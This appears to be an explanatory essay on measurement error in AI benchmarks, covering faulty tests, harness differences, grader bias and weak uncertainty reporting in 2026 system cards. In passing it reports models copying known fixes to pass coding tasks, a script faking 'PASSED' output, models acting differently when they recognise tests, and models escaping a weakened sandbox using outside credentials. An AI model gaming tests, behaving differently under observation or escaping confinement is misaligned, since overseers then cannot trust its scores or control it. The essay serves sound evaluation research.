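Models nevertheless reached 80.3% on this benchmark, or about 587 tasks. If 249 were broken, only 482 were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Weak tests could account for about 69 of these. For the rest, the model must have guessed, remembered or looked up what the tests required. A high score on a faulty benchmark partly measures those other abilities.

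Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro and discarded 89. Some of the team work at Scale AI, which released the benchmark. Their total of 480 is much higher than OpenAI's, mainly because it includes 223 tasks in which they changed only the grading files. About 403 of the 480 had the kinds of faults that make correct solutions fail, and 56 had faults that make a task too easy. Grading errors in this benchmark were therefore far from random and would not average out.

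The repair took 23 engineers 404 hours, but *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that wrong solutions could still pass 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version. The tests alone therefore cannot rule out false passes on the benchmark, though this does not mean that 23% of passes are false.

Mathematics benchmarks have answer keys instead of tests, and experts make mistakes in those too. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The version released in June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Scores rose on the new version, which Epoch AI wrote in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) "shows a significant increase in AI math capabilities". The models it had already tested had not changed, so their scores rose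 because of the changes to the benchmark. Anyone who compares an old model's score on the first version with a new model's score on the second will mistake part of the effect of those changes for progress in the models.

### Prompts, harnesses and settings

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that a model must learn to play without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives one model's scores in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features built by OpenAI that also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

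| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores in the two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%, are 37 points apart. When both harnesses use the same effort setting, the gap ranges from 36 to 80 points, depending on the setting. Changing the effort setting changes the score by up to 45 points in one harness and up to 3 in the other, so a claim such as "more reasoning greatly improves the score" is about the harness as well as the model.

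ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a consistent comparison across companies. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues the opposite. The official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, although OpenAI's own products keep it. Keeping that reasoning and condensing long conversations raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The score with OpenAI's settings is more relevant to a customer who will use OpenAI's products, while a researcher who wants to know what models can do through a minimal interface should care more about the score with the official harness.

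The error comes from reporting a score without its harness or comparing scores from different harnesses. On its launch page, OpenAI presented Astra's 99.9% as showing that the model had reached the benchmark's ceiling. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison between that score and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. In the Standard harness, Astra led by 54.9 points, which is still enormous but much less than the 92.1 points that readers saw.

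The same harness can suit one model better than another, so using it for every model does not remove the problem. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran models with a simple command-line harness called Terminus-2. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, while their developers had reported 57.7% and 53.4%, respectively. If each pair of scores is treated as independent results on 731 tasks, the p-value is about 0.098 for GPT-5.4's lead in the developers' figures and 0.017 for Opus 4.6's lead in the shared harness. Both leads are significant at the Census Bureau's 10% level, although they favor different models. CAIS also blocked access to GitHub, which hosts the projects' code, so the difference in harness may not be the only cause of the reversal.

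Developers also change their own methods between models. Anthropic ran SWE-bench Verified on Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning off and averaged over 5 trials, but ran it on Opus 4.6 with reasoning on and averaged over 25. The number of trials affects only the precision of the score, while the reasoning setting can change the score itself.

### Answers that models look up

SWE-bench tasks come from problems that programmers have already fixed, and the fixes are often on the internet. Jain, who works at Cursor, had an AI system examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro at the model's highest effort setting, and reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that 63% of the successful solutions came from retrieving the known fix. When Cursor restricted internet access and hid the projects' later history, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's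 own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while Opus 4.6's fell by less than a point.

Counting every retrieved solution as a failure would overcorrect. Opus 4.8 retrieved about 400 fixes, yet it solved only about 100 fewer tasks under the restrictions. Similarly, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model that copied fixes for 351 tasks could still solve 237 of them with GitHub blocked. Both models could apparently have solved most of the copied tasks on their own. The restrictions may also have removed some legitimate help, since programmers normally use the internet.

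A larger test set from the same source would contain more fixes to look up, so evaluators have to block access to the fixes instead. For Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results, evaluators remove all project history after the date of each bug report and block network access. Dan and colleagues block all network access except the connection to the model, and also grade each solution in a fresh copy of the project. In the original setup, a script could get full marks without fixing anything by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED".

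### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it will with users, just as people may answer an interviewer differently from how they behave at home. In one of Jain's examples, a model tried to reproduce a bug from 2019, but the bug did not occur because the version of the program installed on its machine was newer than the fix. The model inferred that somebody had already solved the problem and searched for the solution.

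A model may behave better in a safety test if it thinks someone is watching. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer instances of bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

In an invented example, Larch 2 refuses 99% of the harmful requests it recognises as tests and 90% of all others. It recognises 80% of the test requests, so its measured refusal rate is 97.2%. Larch 1 never recognises a test and refuses 92% of harmful requests both in tests and in real use. The test puts Larch 2 ahead by 5.2 percentage points, but with real users Larch 1's refusal rate is 2 points higher. A larger test would make Larch 2's lead look more certain without correcting the error.

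Nobody can estimate the size of this error from the scores. Standard D3 mentions studies of "mode effects", which compare, for example, answers given by telephone with answers given in person. A developer could run the nearest equivalent by giving a model the same requests in an obvious test and in what looks like ordinary use, then comparing the refusal rates. The comparison would reveal a difference only if the model did not recognize the second version as a test.

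### When an error cancels

A comparison depends on the difference between the two models' biases:

observed lead = true lead + (bias in A's score − bias in B's score)

An answer key that is wrong for 5% of items lowers true averages of 84% and 80% to 79.8% and 76.0%, so a 4-point lead shrinks only to 3.8 points. Errors in the first version of FrontierMath seem to have had a similar effect. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reproduces an announcement that correcting them raised scores and left rankings broadly similar.

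Other errors affect models very differently. The table shows four leads before and after a change of method, including two from a second benchmark in Jain's article, SWE-bench Multilingual:

| Comparison | Change of method | Lead before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 over Opus 4.6, SWE-bench Pro | Developers' own figures to a shared harness | 4.3 points | −6.2 points |
| Composer 2.5 over Opus 4.6, SWE-bench Multilingual | Open internet to restricted access | 2.8 points | −4.5 points |
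| GPT-5.4 over Opus 4.6, SWE-bench Multilingual | Open internet to restricted access | 2.7 points | −0.9 points |
| Opus 4.8 over Composer 2.5, SWE-bench Pro | Open internet to restricted access | 12.4 points | 19.0 points |

Three of the four leads reversed. In the last case, both models had looked up answers, but Composer 2.5 had gained more from it, so the error made Opus 4.8's lead look smaller than it was.

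An error that affects all models equally, and so cancels when they are compared, can stop cancelling as models improve. When models fail half of a benchmark, a few dozen impossible tasks lower all their scores by about the same amount. Once models solve nearly all the sound tasks, their scores can differ mostly on the faulty ones, where the top model may be the one that has memorized the original fix. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion about SWE-bench Verified, where the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

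If the biases do not cancel, more items make a false claim more likely. Suppose two models are equally good, but a flaw in the harness gives one of them an extra 2 percentage points. With 500 items and models that differ on 16% of them, the favored model would score significantly better on a paired test at the 5% level about 20% of the time. With 2,000 items this would happen about 61% of the time, and with 10,000 almost always. Without the flaw, it would happen 2.5% of the time for any number of items.

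### How few errors it takes

Moore and colleagues warn that "a small amount of nonsampling error can cause a borderline difference to appear significant", or to lose its significance. Models A and B show how small the amount can be. On 500 bug reports, A solved 48 that B did not, and B solved 32 that A did not. Suppose that someone checks A's solutions and finds that one or two of those 48 do not really fix the bug:

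| A's wins reclassified as failures | A's lead | 90% interval | p-value, paired test | p-value, exact McNemar test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 points | 0.3 to 6.1 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 3.0 points | 0.1 to 5.9 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 2.8 points | −0.1 to 5.7 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

At the 10% level, reclassifying one result makes the exact test nonsignificant, and reclassifying two makes the paired test nonsignificant. Two results are 0.5% of A's 400 successes.

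In a break-even analysis, the evaluator calculates how much bias would change the conclusion and judges whether that much is plausible, without estimating the actual bias. The lower end of the confidence interval is a quick way to find this amount. The interval for A's lead begins 0.3 points above zero, so a bias of 0.3 points in A's favour, or between one and two bug reports, is enough to change the conclusion. Removing the lead altogether would take 16 reclassified results.

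Two marking errors in 400 could remove the significance of A's lead over B, and given the error rates that auditors have found in coding benchmarks, nobody could confidently rule them out. A lead of 10 points with the same standard error would be more secure. Its interval would begin at about 7 points, and it would take about 35 errors in A's favour to remove its significance, not counting errors that affected both models equally. A developer could publish this break-even number beside any important comparison, because calculating it requires only the results.

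### Re-marking a random sample

An evaluator can also estimate the bias. The evaluator draws some of the items at random, has experts check both models' results on them, and calculates the average correction to the lead. Adding this correction to the lead on all the items removes the bias on average, provided that the experts are right. If the evaluator re-marks m of n items, the standard error of the corrected lead is:

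$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_d^2}{n} + \left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)\frac{s_e^2}{m}}$$

Here s_d is the standard deviation of the correct item-by-item differences, and s_e is that of the corrections. Suppose that experts re-mark 100 of the 500 bug reports and find only two errors, both cases where A was wrongly marked as passing. The average correction is −2 points, so A's lead falls from 3.2 points to 1.2. The standard error rises from 1.8 to about 2.2 points because the correction is also estimated from a sample. The 90% interval for the corrected lead runs from about −2.4 to 4.8 points.

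Finding no mistakes in the 100 reports would not be enough to support the original claim. Even if 13 wrong marks remained among the other 400, a random check of 100 would have had more than a 5% chance of finding none, and two wrong marks are enough to overturn the conclusion. For a borderline result, the evaluator has to check far more reports. The 80 on which the models' results differ are the best place to start, but a full check must also include the others, because both models may have been marked as passing on a report that only B solved.

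The correction works only with a random sample, so it can't use OpenAI's audit of often-failed tasks. *Auditing Reward Hackability* spread its sample across the software projects, so its finding of 23 faulty tasks in 100 supports a rough estimate that between about 16% and 32% of the whole benchmark's tasks are faulty.

### Putting a bound on the bias

Experts cannot correct some errors by re-marking answers, because they cannot know how a model would have behaved if it had not recognised a test, or whether it would have solved a task that timed out. In these cases, the evaluator can put bounds on the size of the bias.

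The error from missing results is limited, since each missing item can only be right or wrong. Suppose A's 500 results include five timeouts counted as failures, all on reports that B also failed. If A would have solved all five, its lead would be 4.2 points instead of 3.2. If B's results also included five such timeouts, on different reports, the lead without timeouts could be anywhere from 2.2 to 4.2 points. These limits apply only to the 500 reports and do not include sampling error.

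For other errors, the evaluator has to choose a largest plausible difference in bias, D, and add it to both ends of the confidence interval:

$$\text{lead} \pm (1.645\,SE + D)$$

If D is 1 point, A's 90% interval widens from 0.3–6.1 to −0.7–7.1. The choice of D needs evidence, such as scores for both models in several harnesses. The developer should publish that evidence because a small D makes its claim look stronger. Like an equivalence margin, D should be fixed before anyone sees the result.

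The formula also helps an evaluator decide how to spend money. Doubling the test set from 500 bug reports to 1,000 would reduce the sampling part of the margin from 2.9 points to 2.1. If D is 2 points because neither model's internet access was controlled, blocking that access might reduce D to 1 point or less. That would narrow the interval more than the extra bug reports would, and it would probably cost less.

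## Errors made by human and model graders

Re-marking corrects a score only if the experts who re-mark are right, and many tests have no answer key. For example, deciding whether a reply counts as a refusal requires judgement. Developers often leave such decisions to a model grader (also called an LLM judge), a language model that scores another model's answers. Both human and model graders sometimes count a reply as a refusal when it isn't one, and sometimes miss a real refusal. A short formula gives the effect of these errors on the measured rate.

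### How a grader's mistakes change a rate

Suppose a grader looks for failures, such as harmful replies. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good answers that it passes. If the true failure rate is θ, the measured rate is on average:

$$\text{measured rate} = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta) \times (1-\text{specificity})$$

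The measured failure rate counts both the failures that the grader catches and the good answers that it wrongly flags. When failures are rare, the wrongly flagged answers can outnumber the real failures. For example, suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, and the grader catches every failure (perfect sensitivity) but wrongly flags 1% of good answers (99% specificity). The measured rate is then 1.1%, and about ten in eleven flagged answers are good.

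If the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity for two models, its mistakes shrink the difference between them but cannot create one. The measured difference is the true difference multiplied by Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, a true difference of 4 points is measured as 3.4 points.

The danger comes when the grader treats the models differently. Suppose Larch 2 and Alder both fail 10% of the time. The grader catches every failure, but it wrongly flags 2% of Larch 2's good answers and 5% of Alder's, perhaps because Alder has a blunter style. The measured rates are 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 11.8% for Larch 2 and 10% + 0.9 × 5% = 14.5% for Alder. If the results match these averages, an unpaired test gives:

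| Answers per model | Measured difference | Standard error | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.7 points | 2.1 points | 1.3 | 0.21 |
| 5,000 | 2.7 points | 0.7 points | 4.0 | 0.00006 |
| 50,000 | 2.7 points | 0.2 points | 12.6 | practically 0 |

More data makes a false difference between the models look certain. The developer could truthfully say that the grader is right about 97% of the time, but that figure combines the grader's accuracy on both models and doesn't show how it differs between them.

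### Graders that are harder on one model

Graders err in different directions, so no single adjustment can correct them all. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as graders and found that roughly 60–65% of the mistakes made by the best three were wrong answers accepted as correct. *UDHRBench* (2026), which concerns human rights, found that several graders missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable replies, by about twenty to one in the case of Fanar. Another grader more often flagged acceptable replies than missed violations.

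Researchers can use a benchmark's answer key to check whether a grader's accuracy depends on the model it is grading. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested two model graders on answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro. On biology, the raw grades put Gemma 3 behind Qwen 2.5 by 12.7 points with one grader and 11.5 with the other, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. According to the answer key, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points ahead. The graders could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones (J of 0.09 and 0.18, where 0 is chance), but they did better with Qwen 2.5's (0.38 and 0.53). Fiedler presents biology as a severe case. In mathematics, where the models were practically tied, the raw grades put Gemma 3 significantly behind, by about 4 points.

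The same problem arises when researchers compare prompts. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about invented cities, films and scientists under six prompt conditions, some of which pressed the model to answer. An automatic grader marked whether each reply made an unsupported claim, using fixed rules and, for ambiguous replies, a language model. The grader agreed with a reference rater on 92.4% of a balanced sample of 288 replies, but its false-positive rate ranged from 0.026 under one prompt condition to 0.333 under another.

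Those extremes come from 1 mistake in 38 replies and 7 in 21, and the differences between conditions were not statistically significant (p = 0.105). The reference rater was also a language model, so the study measures disagreement between two automatic methods, not error against a known truth. A further comparison, on 300 matched combinations of model and question, gives firmer evidence of a distortion. The automatic grader found 9.3 points more unsupported claims after a message expressing certainty than after a neutral one, while the reference rater found 2.3 points more (95% interval −3.2 to 7.8). The 7.0-point gap between the two estimates had an interval of 1.3 to 12.8, which excludes zero.

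### Why more items do not remove a grader's preferences

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, splits the variation in model-graded scores into its sources. Some systems are better than others, some items are harder and some graders are stricter. If all systems face the same items and graders, difficulty and strictness cancel when an evaluator compares two systems. The error variance that remains for each system is:

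$$V_{\text{error}} = \frac{V_{\text{item}}}{I} + \frac{V_{\text{grader}}}{G} + \frac{V_{\text{both}} + V_{\text{repeat}}/R}{I \times G}$$

Here I, G and R are the numbers of items, graders and repeated gradings. V_item arises because different systems do well on different items. V_grader, the system-by-grader variance, arises because graders have lasting preferences for particular systems. V_both comes from preferences that graders show only on particular items, and V_repeat is noise between repeated gradings.

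More items do not reduce the system-by-grader term, because only the number of graders divides it. A grader that likes long answers will favour a wordy model on the thousandth item as much as on the first. With one grader and unlimited items, reliability, the share of variance due to real differences between systems, can therefore rise no higher than:

$$\frac{V_{\text{system}}}{V_{\text{system}} + V_{\text{grader}}}$$

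where V_system is the variance between systems. Anand estimated this ceiling from about 350,000 gradings on a scale of 0 to 5. The 42 systems in the main panel were 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Three sets of items came from public benchmarks, and Anand chose a fourth for its power to separate systems. By convention, a reliability of 0.8 is adequate.

| Items | Ceiling, nine graders | Ceiling, six graders | Graders needed for 0.8, from nine | Graders needed for 0.8, from six |
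|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Chosen by Anand | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns assume 30 items and three gradings of each answer. The conclusions depend heavily on which graders an evaluator includes. The nine graders include a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate of another grader accessed through a different provider. Without these three, one grader can reach 0.8 on three of the four sets. Anand treats the results for the six current models as the main ones, which seems right because few evaluators would choose the other three.

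The scoring instructions also affect these figures, which come from a generic rubric. With MT-Bench's own template, scale and reference answers, the ceiling on matched material rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of graders needed to reach 0.8 fell from 18 to 3.

Anand calculates "minimum detectable differences", the smallest observed differences that would be significant at the 5% level. With 30 items, one grader and one run, they range from 0.58 to 1.24 points, based on all nine graders. Unlimited items would lower them only to between 0.40 and 1.09. Requiring 80% power would raise the MT-Bench figure from 0.63 to 0.90. The median of 60 improvements that Anand collected from published papers was 0.28 points on the same scale, though most of them came from benchmarks whose noise the study had not measured.

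The work is a preprint by a single author, who shares the data only on request, so its numbers need independent confirmation. The formula is standard in educational testing and does not depend on those numbers.

Whether the system-by-grader term counts as error depends on the claim, as it does with items. The claim "This grader gives Larch 2 a higher average than Alder" is about one grader, and enough items can establish it. The claim "Larch 2 writes better answers" implies that other competent graders would agree, so the margin of error should include disagreement among graders.

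### Asking which answer is better

In pairwise grading, the grader sees two answers and picks the better one. Anand had four model graders compare 12 systems with a fixed baseline on 24 items, in both orders of presentation. Dropping incomplete results left 11 systems in the balanced analysis. The ceiling for one grader was 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1.000), and he concludes that one grader is enough.

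That conclusion holds for systems that differ widely, as these did, with win rates against the baseline ranging from 10% to 87%. A ceiling depends on the graders' disagreement relative to the spread between systems, so a wide spread raises it. For systems with similar win rates, the smallest significant difference is more informative. The published variances imply that, with one grader and unlimited items, a lead in win rate would have to exceed about 9 points to be significant. Anand gives 10.1 points for 500 items.

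Pairwise grading also introduces an order bias. The same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than second. A developer that always put its own model first would gain about 4.3 points over a balanced test. The advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one of them, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the bias. The evaluator should run every comparison in both orders and average the results, which doubles the number of gradings.

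### Averaging over graders and prompts

The wording of a grader's instructions and the choice of grader also affect a score reported on its own. In two applications, one on safety and one on political ideology, Messing found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small because they did not allow for these choices.

In the safety application, three model graders rated 141 replies to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the graders' average ratings accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and their disagreements about particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the instructions had little effect on average (under 0.5% of the variance), but its effect differed between graders, which accounted for another 12.4%.

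Much of this error would cancel in a comparison, because a strict grader lowers every model's score, but it would remain in a threshold claim such as "Larch 2 gives harmful replies less than 3% of the time". Messing's analysis does not separate out a grader's preference for particular models, which limits comparisons in Anand's study. The two analyses therefore apply to different kinds of claim, and their percentages are not comparable.

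Messing also simulated larger samples from Chatbot Arena battles, using one model grader and one prompt. With 2,000 battles, nominal 95% intervals contained the average over three graders and five prompts only 78% of the time. Adding battles narrowed the intervals around the result for that one grader and prompt. The simulation used the average across graders and prompts as its benchmark, not human opinion, so it shows that a score depends on the grader but not which grader is right.

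Messing projects that using three graders with three prompts each would cut the standard error on the safety benchmark by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding two more prompts per grader and running everything eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. (MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, funded the work.) Averaging also raised agreement between ratings on a five-point scale and human votes in Chatbot Arena from 67.0% to 72.5%, but the gain for pairwise grading was only 1.3 points.

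Averaging graders' scores reduces error to the extent that the graders make different mistakes. In Anand's study, open models from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as models from the same family, so three graders from one company are less independent than three from different companies. Using the same model through another provider added almost no independence.

A panel of graders cannot remove a preference that all its members share. On the public item sets, answer length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems. Some of this effect of length may be deserved, since a longer answer can be more complete, but agreement among graders cannot show how much.

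Repeated gradings can also overstate how consistent graders are. At first, 99.8% of Anand's repeats returned a stored copy of the earlier response, which made the graders look perfectly consistent.

### Correcting scores with human labels

To remove a bias that all the graders share, an evaluator needs labels from outside the panel. As with the re-marked bug reports, people can check a random subsample to correct the full set. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference:

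$$\text{corrected rate} = \text{grader's rate on all answers} + \text{average of (human label − grader's label) on the checked answers}$$

Kawano and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference (PPI) is equivalent to the difference estimator of survey sampling. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the model grader's contribution by a weight estimated from the data. If the model grader is useless, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

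In the example of Larch 2 and Alder, suppose people check a random 500 of each model's 5,000 answers and make no mistakes. On average, the correction removes the false difference of 2.7 points:

| Method | Average difference (true value 0) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Model grader alone, 5,000 answers per model | 2.7 points | 0.7 points |
| Human labels alone, 500 per model | 0 | 1.9 points |
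| Both combined | 0 | 1.2 points |

The corrected result is less precise than the raw one, but it estimates the right quantity. The value of the model grader depends on ρ, the correlation between its labels and the human ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the equivalent number of human labels when people check m of n answers:

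$$m_{\text{effective}} = \frac{m}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)}$$

If humans label 100 of 5,000 graded answers and ρ² = 0.4, the evaluator has the equivalent of 164 human labels. If ρ² = 0.8, the evaluator has the equivalent of 463. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a grader with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using.

Many researchers instead report that the grader agrees well with people and then test its raw scores, which is unsafe. In Arawjo's simulations of biased graders, tests meant to have a 5% false-positive rate had a rate of about 37% with right-or-wrong labels and a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 means agreement at chance level and 1 means perfect agreement). For ratings on a scale, the risk of a false positive was often greatest when agreement was high, probably because a consistent grader adds little random noise, so even a small bias becomes statistically significant.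 The corrected tests kept false-positive rates close to 5%.

The method requires the checked answers to be a random sample. In a deployed system, people often review conversations because of a complaint or an automatic flag, and Kawano and colleagues warn that the correction is then biased too. Keeping the sampling valid is even harder when a leaderboard chooses its next human comparisons based on earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) offers a method for such cases but concludes that some random human sampling is still necessary as long as the model grader is imperfect.

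The evaluator must not use the same human labels to adjust the grader's instructions, since this would make the grader's errors look smaller than they are. The sample must also be large enough to contain some grading errors. Arawjo advises at least 30 human labels for each condition, but a random sample of 30 of Alder's answers would contain no grading errors about a quarter of the time, and the correction would then be zero.

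Another remedy solves the misclassification formula for the true rate:

$$\theta = \frac{\text{measured rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. With the correct specificities (98% for Larch 2 and 95% for Alder), it gives 10% for both. The evaluator has to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity from human-checked answers, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to make the interval account for the uncertainty in those estimates.

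An evaluator who saves money by estimating sensitivity and specificity once, then applying them to every model, assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for all models, which is in doubt. If the evaluator used the average specificity of 96.5% for both models, the false difference would grow from 2.7 to 2.8 points. In Fiedler's biology example, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points ahead but measured 12.7 points behind, and correcting with shared figures widened the deficit to 33.0 points.

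Separate calibration for each model avoids this assumption but can leave too much uncertainty. In the same example, it gave an interval from −63.5 to 52.8 points. PPI++ gave an estimate in the right direction, 14.9 points, but its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 excluded the true value. Crayton had only 48 calibration replies for each prompt, and one corrected difference of 3.2 points had an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. When the grader is this poor or human labels are this few, the developer should weaken the claim or collect more labels.

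### When human graders disagree

Every correction treats the human labels as the truth, although human graders also disagree with each other. Anand reanalysed a study in which three experts and five crowd workers rated summaries of 100 articles by 16 systems. The system-by-grader variance, relative to the real differences between systems, was 0.34 for experts, 0.67 for crowd workers and 0.07 to 0.13 for model graders. By the formula above, the reliability ceiling would be about 0.75 for one expert and 0.60 for one crowd worker. The comparison covers one aspect of an old summarisation task, which may favour the model graders.

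Graders can be consistent without being correct. In the same data, moving from one model grader and 10 items to nine graders and 50 items raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, but the rank correlation with the experts' consensus rose only from 0.596 to 0.710. The model graders were still poor at identifying the experts' top three systems.

Agreement with a single person is also hard to interpret. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with human votes in 68.34% of 39,716 chatbot comparisons. The other 32% are not all mistakes, because users disagree with each other. If 70% of users prefer one answer and 30% the other, a grader that always picks the more popular answer will agree with a randomly chosen user 70% of the time.

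What should count as a correct grade depends on the question. If experts disagree about whether a program works or a proof is valid, at least one of them is wrong, and a more careful check can often settle it. But there may be no fact that settles whether a refusal was helpful enough, in which case the rubric and the rule for combining votes define what the test measures. In Messing's safety data, disagreement was concentrated in the 6% of cases that were borderline, many of which depended on this kind of judgement.

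The rule for combining graders' verdicts can change the measured failure rate considerably. Suppose three experts review 500 replies. All three call 20 of them harmful, exactly two call another 12 harmful, and only one calls a further 18 harmful. The failure rate is 4% if the verdict must be unanimous, 6.4% by majority and 10% if one objection is enough. For a severe hazard, one objection may be a sensible reason to investigate, but a developer must choose the rule before seeing the results and apply it to every model.

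For a comparison, the developer should also calculate the lead using each expert's labels separately. If Larch 2 is ahead on every expert's labels, their disagreement affects the size of the lead but not its direction. If different experts' labels put different models ahead, the developer should report that and not just the result of a majority vote. The experts should not know which model wrote which answer, because any preference they have for one of the models would bias the correction.

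## What model documents report about uncertainty

To check a claim that one model beats another, an outsider needs to know how many items the models answered, how many runs each had, which harness they used and on which items their results differed. Only the tester has these facts, so outsiders depend on what the tester publishes. The examples below come from a handful of documents published in 2026, most of them Anthropic's, which is too few to show how common any practice is.

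### Comparisons in system cards and launch announcements

The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) compares the model with earlier ones more than a dozen times, mostly using adverbs instead of figures. The model's results on standard safety tests were "broadly comparable" to those of its predecessor, Claude Opus 5. Its rate of harmless responses to single requests was "slightly lower", mainly because of requests about illegal substances. Anthropic deserves credit for including unfavourable results, such as Opus 5.5 refusing malicious requests less often than any other model in one set of tests. But readers cannot tell whether "slightly" means half a point or three points, or whether chance could explain the difference.

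In one sentence, Anthropic writes that the new model's results on election integrity were slightly lower than those of Opus 5 "but within the margin of error", and that the new model was "slightly more even-handed on political prompts". Anthropic adds a caveat only to the decline, so readers may take the improvement to be significant. The Census Bureau's all-or-none rule for marking significant differences in tables would suit a summary like this one.

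"Margin of error" is also ambiguous. If Anthropic means the margin for one model's score, a paired test could find a difference smaller than that margin significant, provided the two models' results are strongly correlated.

The summary also states that Opus 5.5 "meets or exceeds" Opus 5 and another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, on every cyber evaluation in the card. This could mean that its observed score was never lower. The statement would then simply describe the results, and a long unbroken series of them would be good evidence of an overall improvement. If two models were equally good, the newer one would win ten out of ten independent tests only about once in 1,000 times. But "meets" could also cover small deficits that were not statistically significant. In that case it is a claim of parity, and needs a margin defining how large a deficit still counts as parity.

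Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes Mythos 5.1 in its summary as "substantially" better than Opus 5 on "almost all" cyber evaluations and names four of them. Anthropic writes in both cards that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safeguards. As with Larch 2's 300 attempts, the value of such a statement depends on the number and variety of the testers' attempts.

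Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. The launch page, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), advertises outputs "up to 30% faster" than the previous versions, a figure that gives the largest gain but not the average.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to confine a model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. If the scenarios are independent, the 95% interval for Mythos 5.2's rate minus Opus 5.5's runs from about −1.3 to 0.9 percentage points, so the test does not show which model escapes less often.

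The fall from 21% to 3.1% has an interval of about 16 to 20 points, so it is far too large to be sampling error. But Help Net Security reports that the new models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the fall may therefore reflect the models' better recognition of tests.

An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it had tried missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Readers can't judge this figure without the number of bugs. Two bugs out of 12 would give a 95% interval of 2% to 48%, and 200 out of 1,200 would give 15% to 19%.

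The table shows what readers learn about six results from the news report, the two executive summaries and the reports of two independent evaluators, METR and the UK AI Security Institute.

| Result | Items or attempts | Uncertainty | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, finding known vulnerabilities | 1,829 vulnerabilities | None | Opus 5.5's safeguards disabled |
| Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, escaping a sandbox | More than 1,800 scenarios | None | Sandbox deliberately weakened |
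| Opus 5.5 and Opus 5, election integrity | None | "Within the margin of error" | None |
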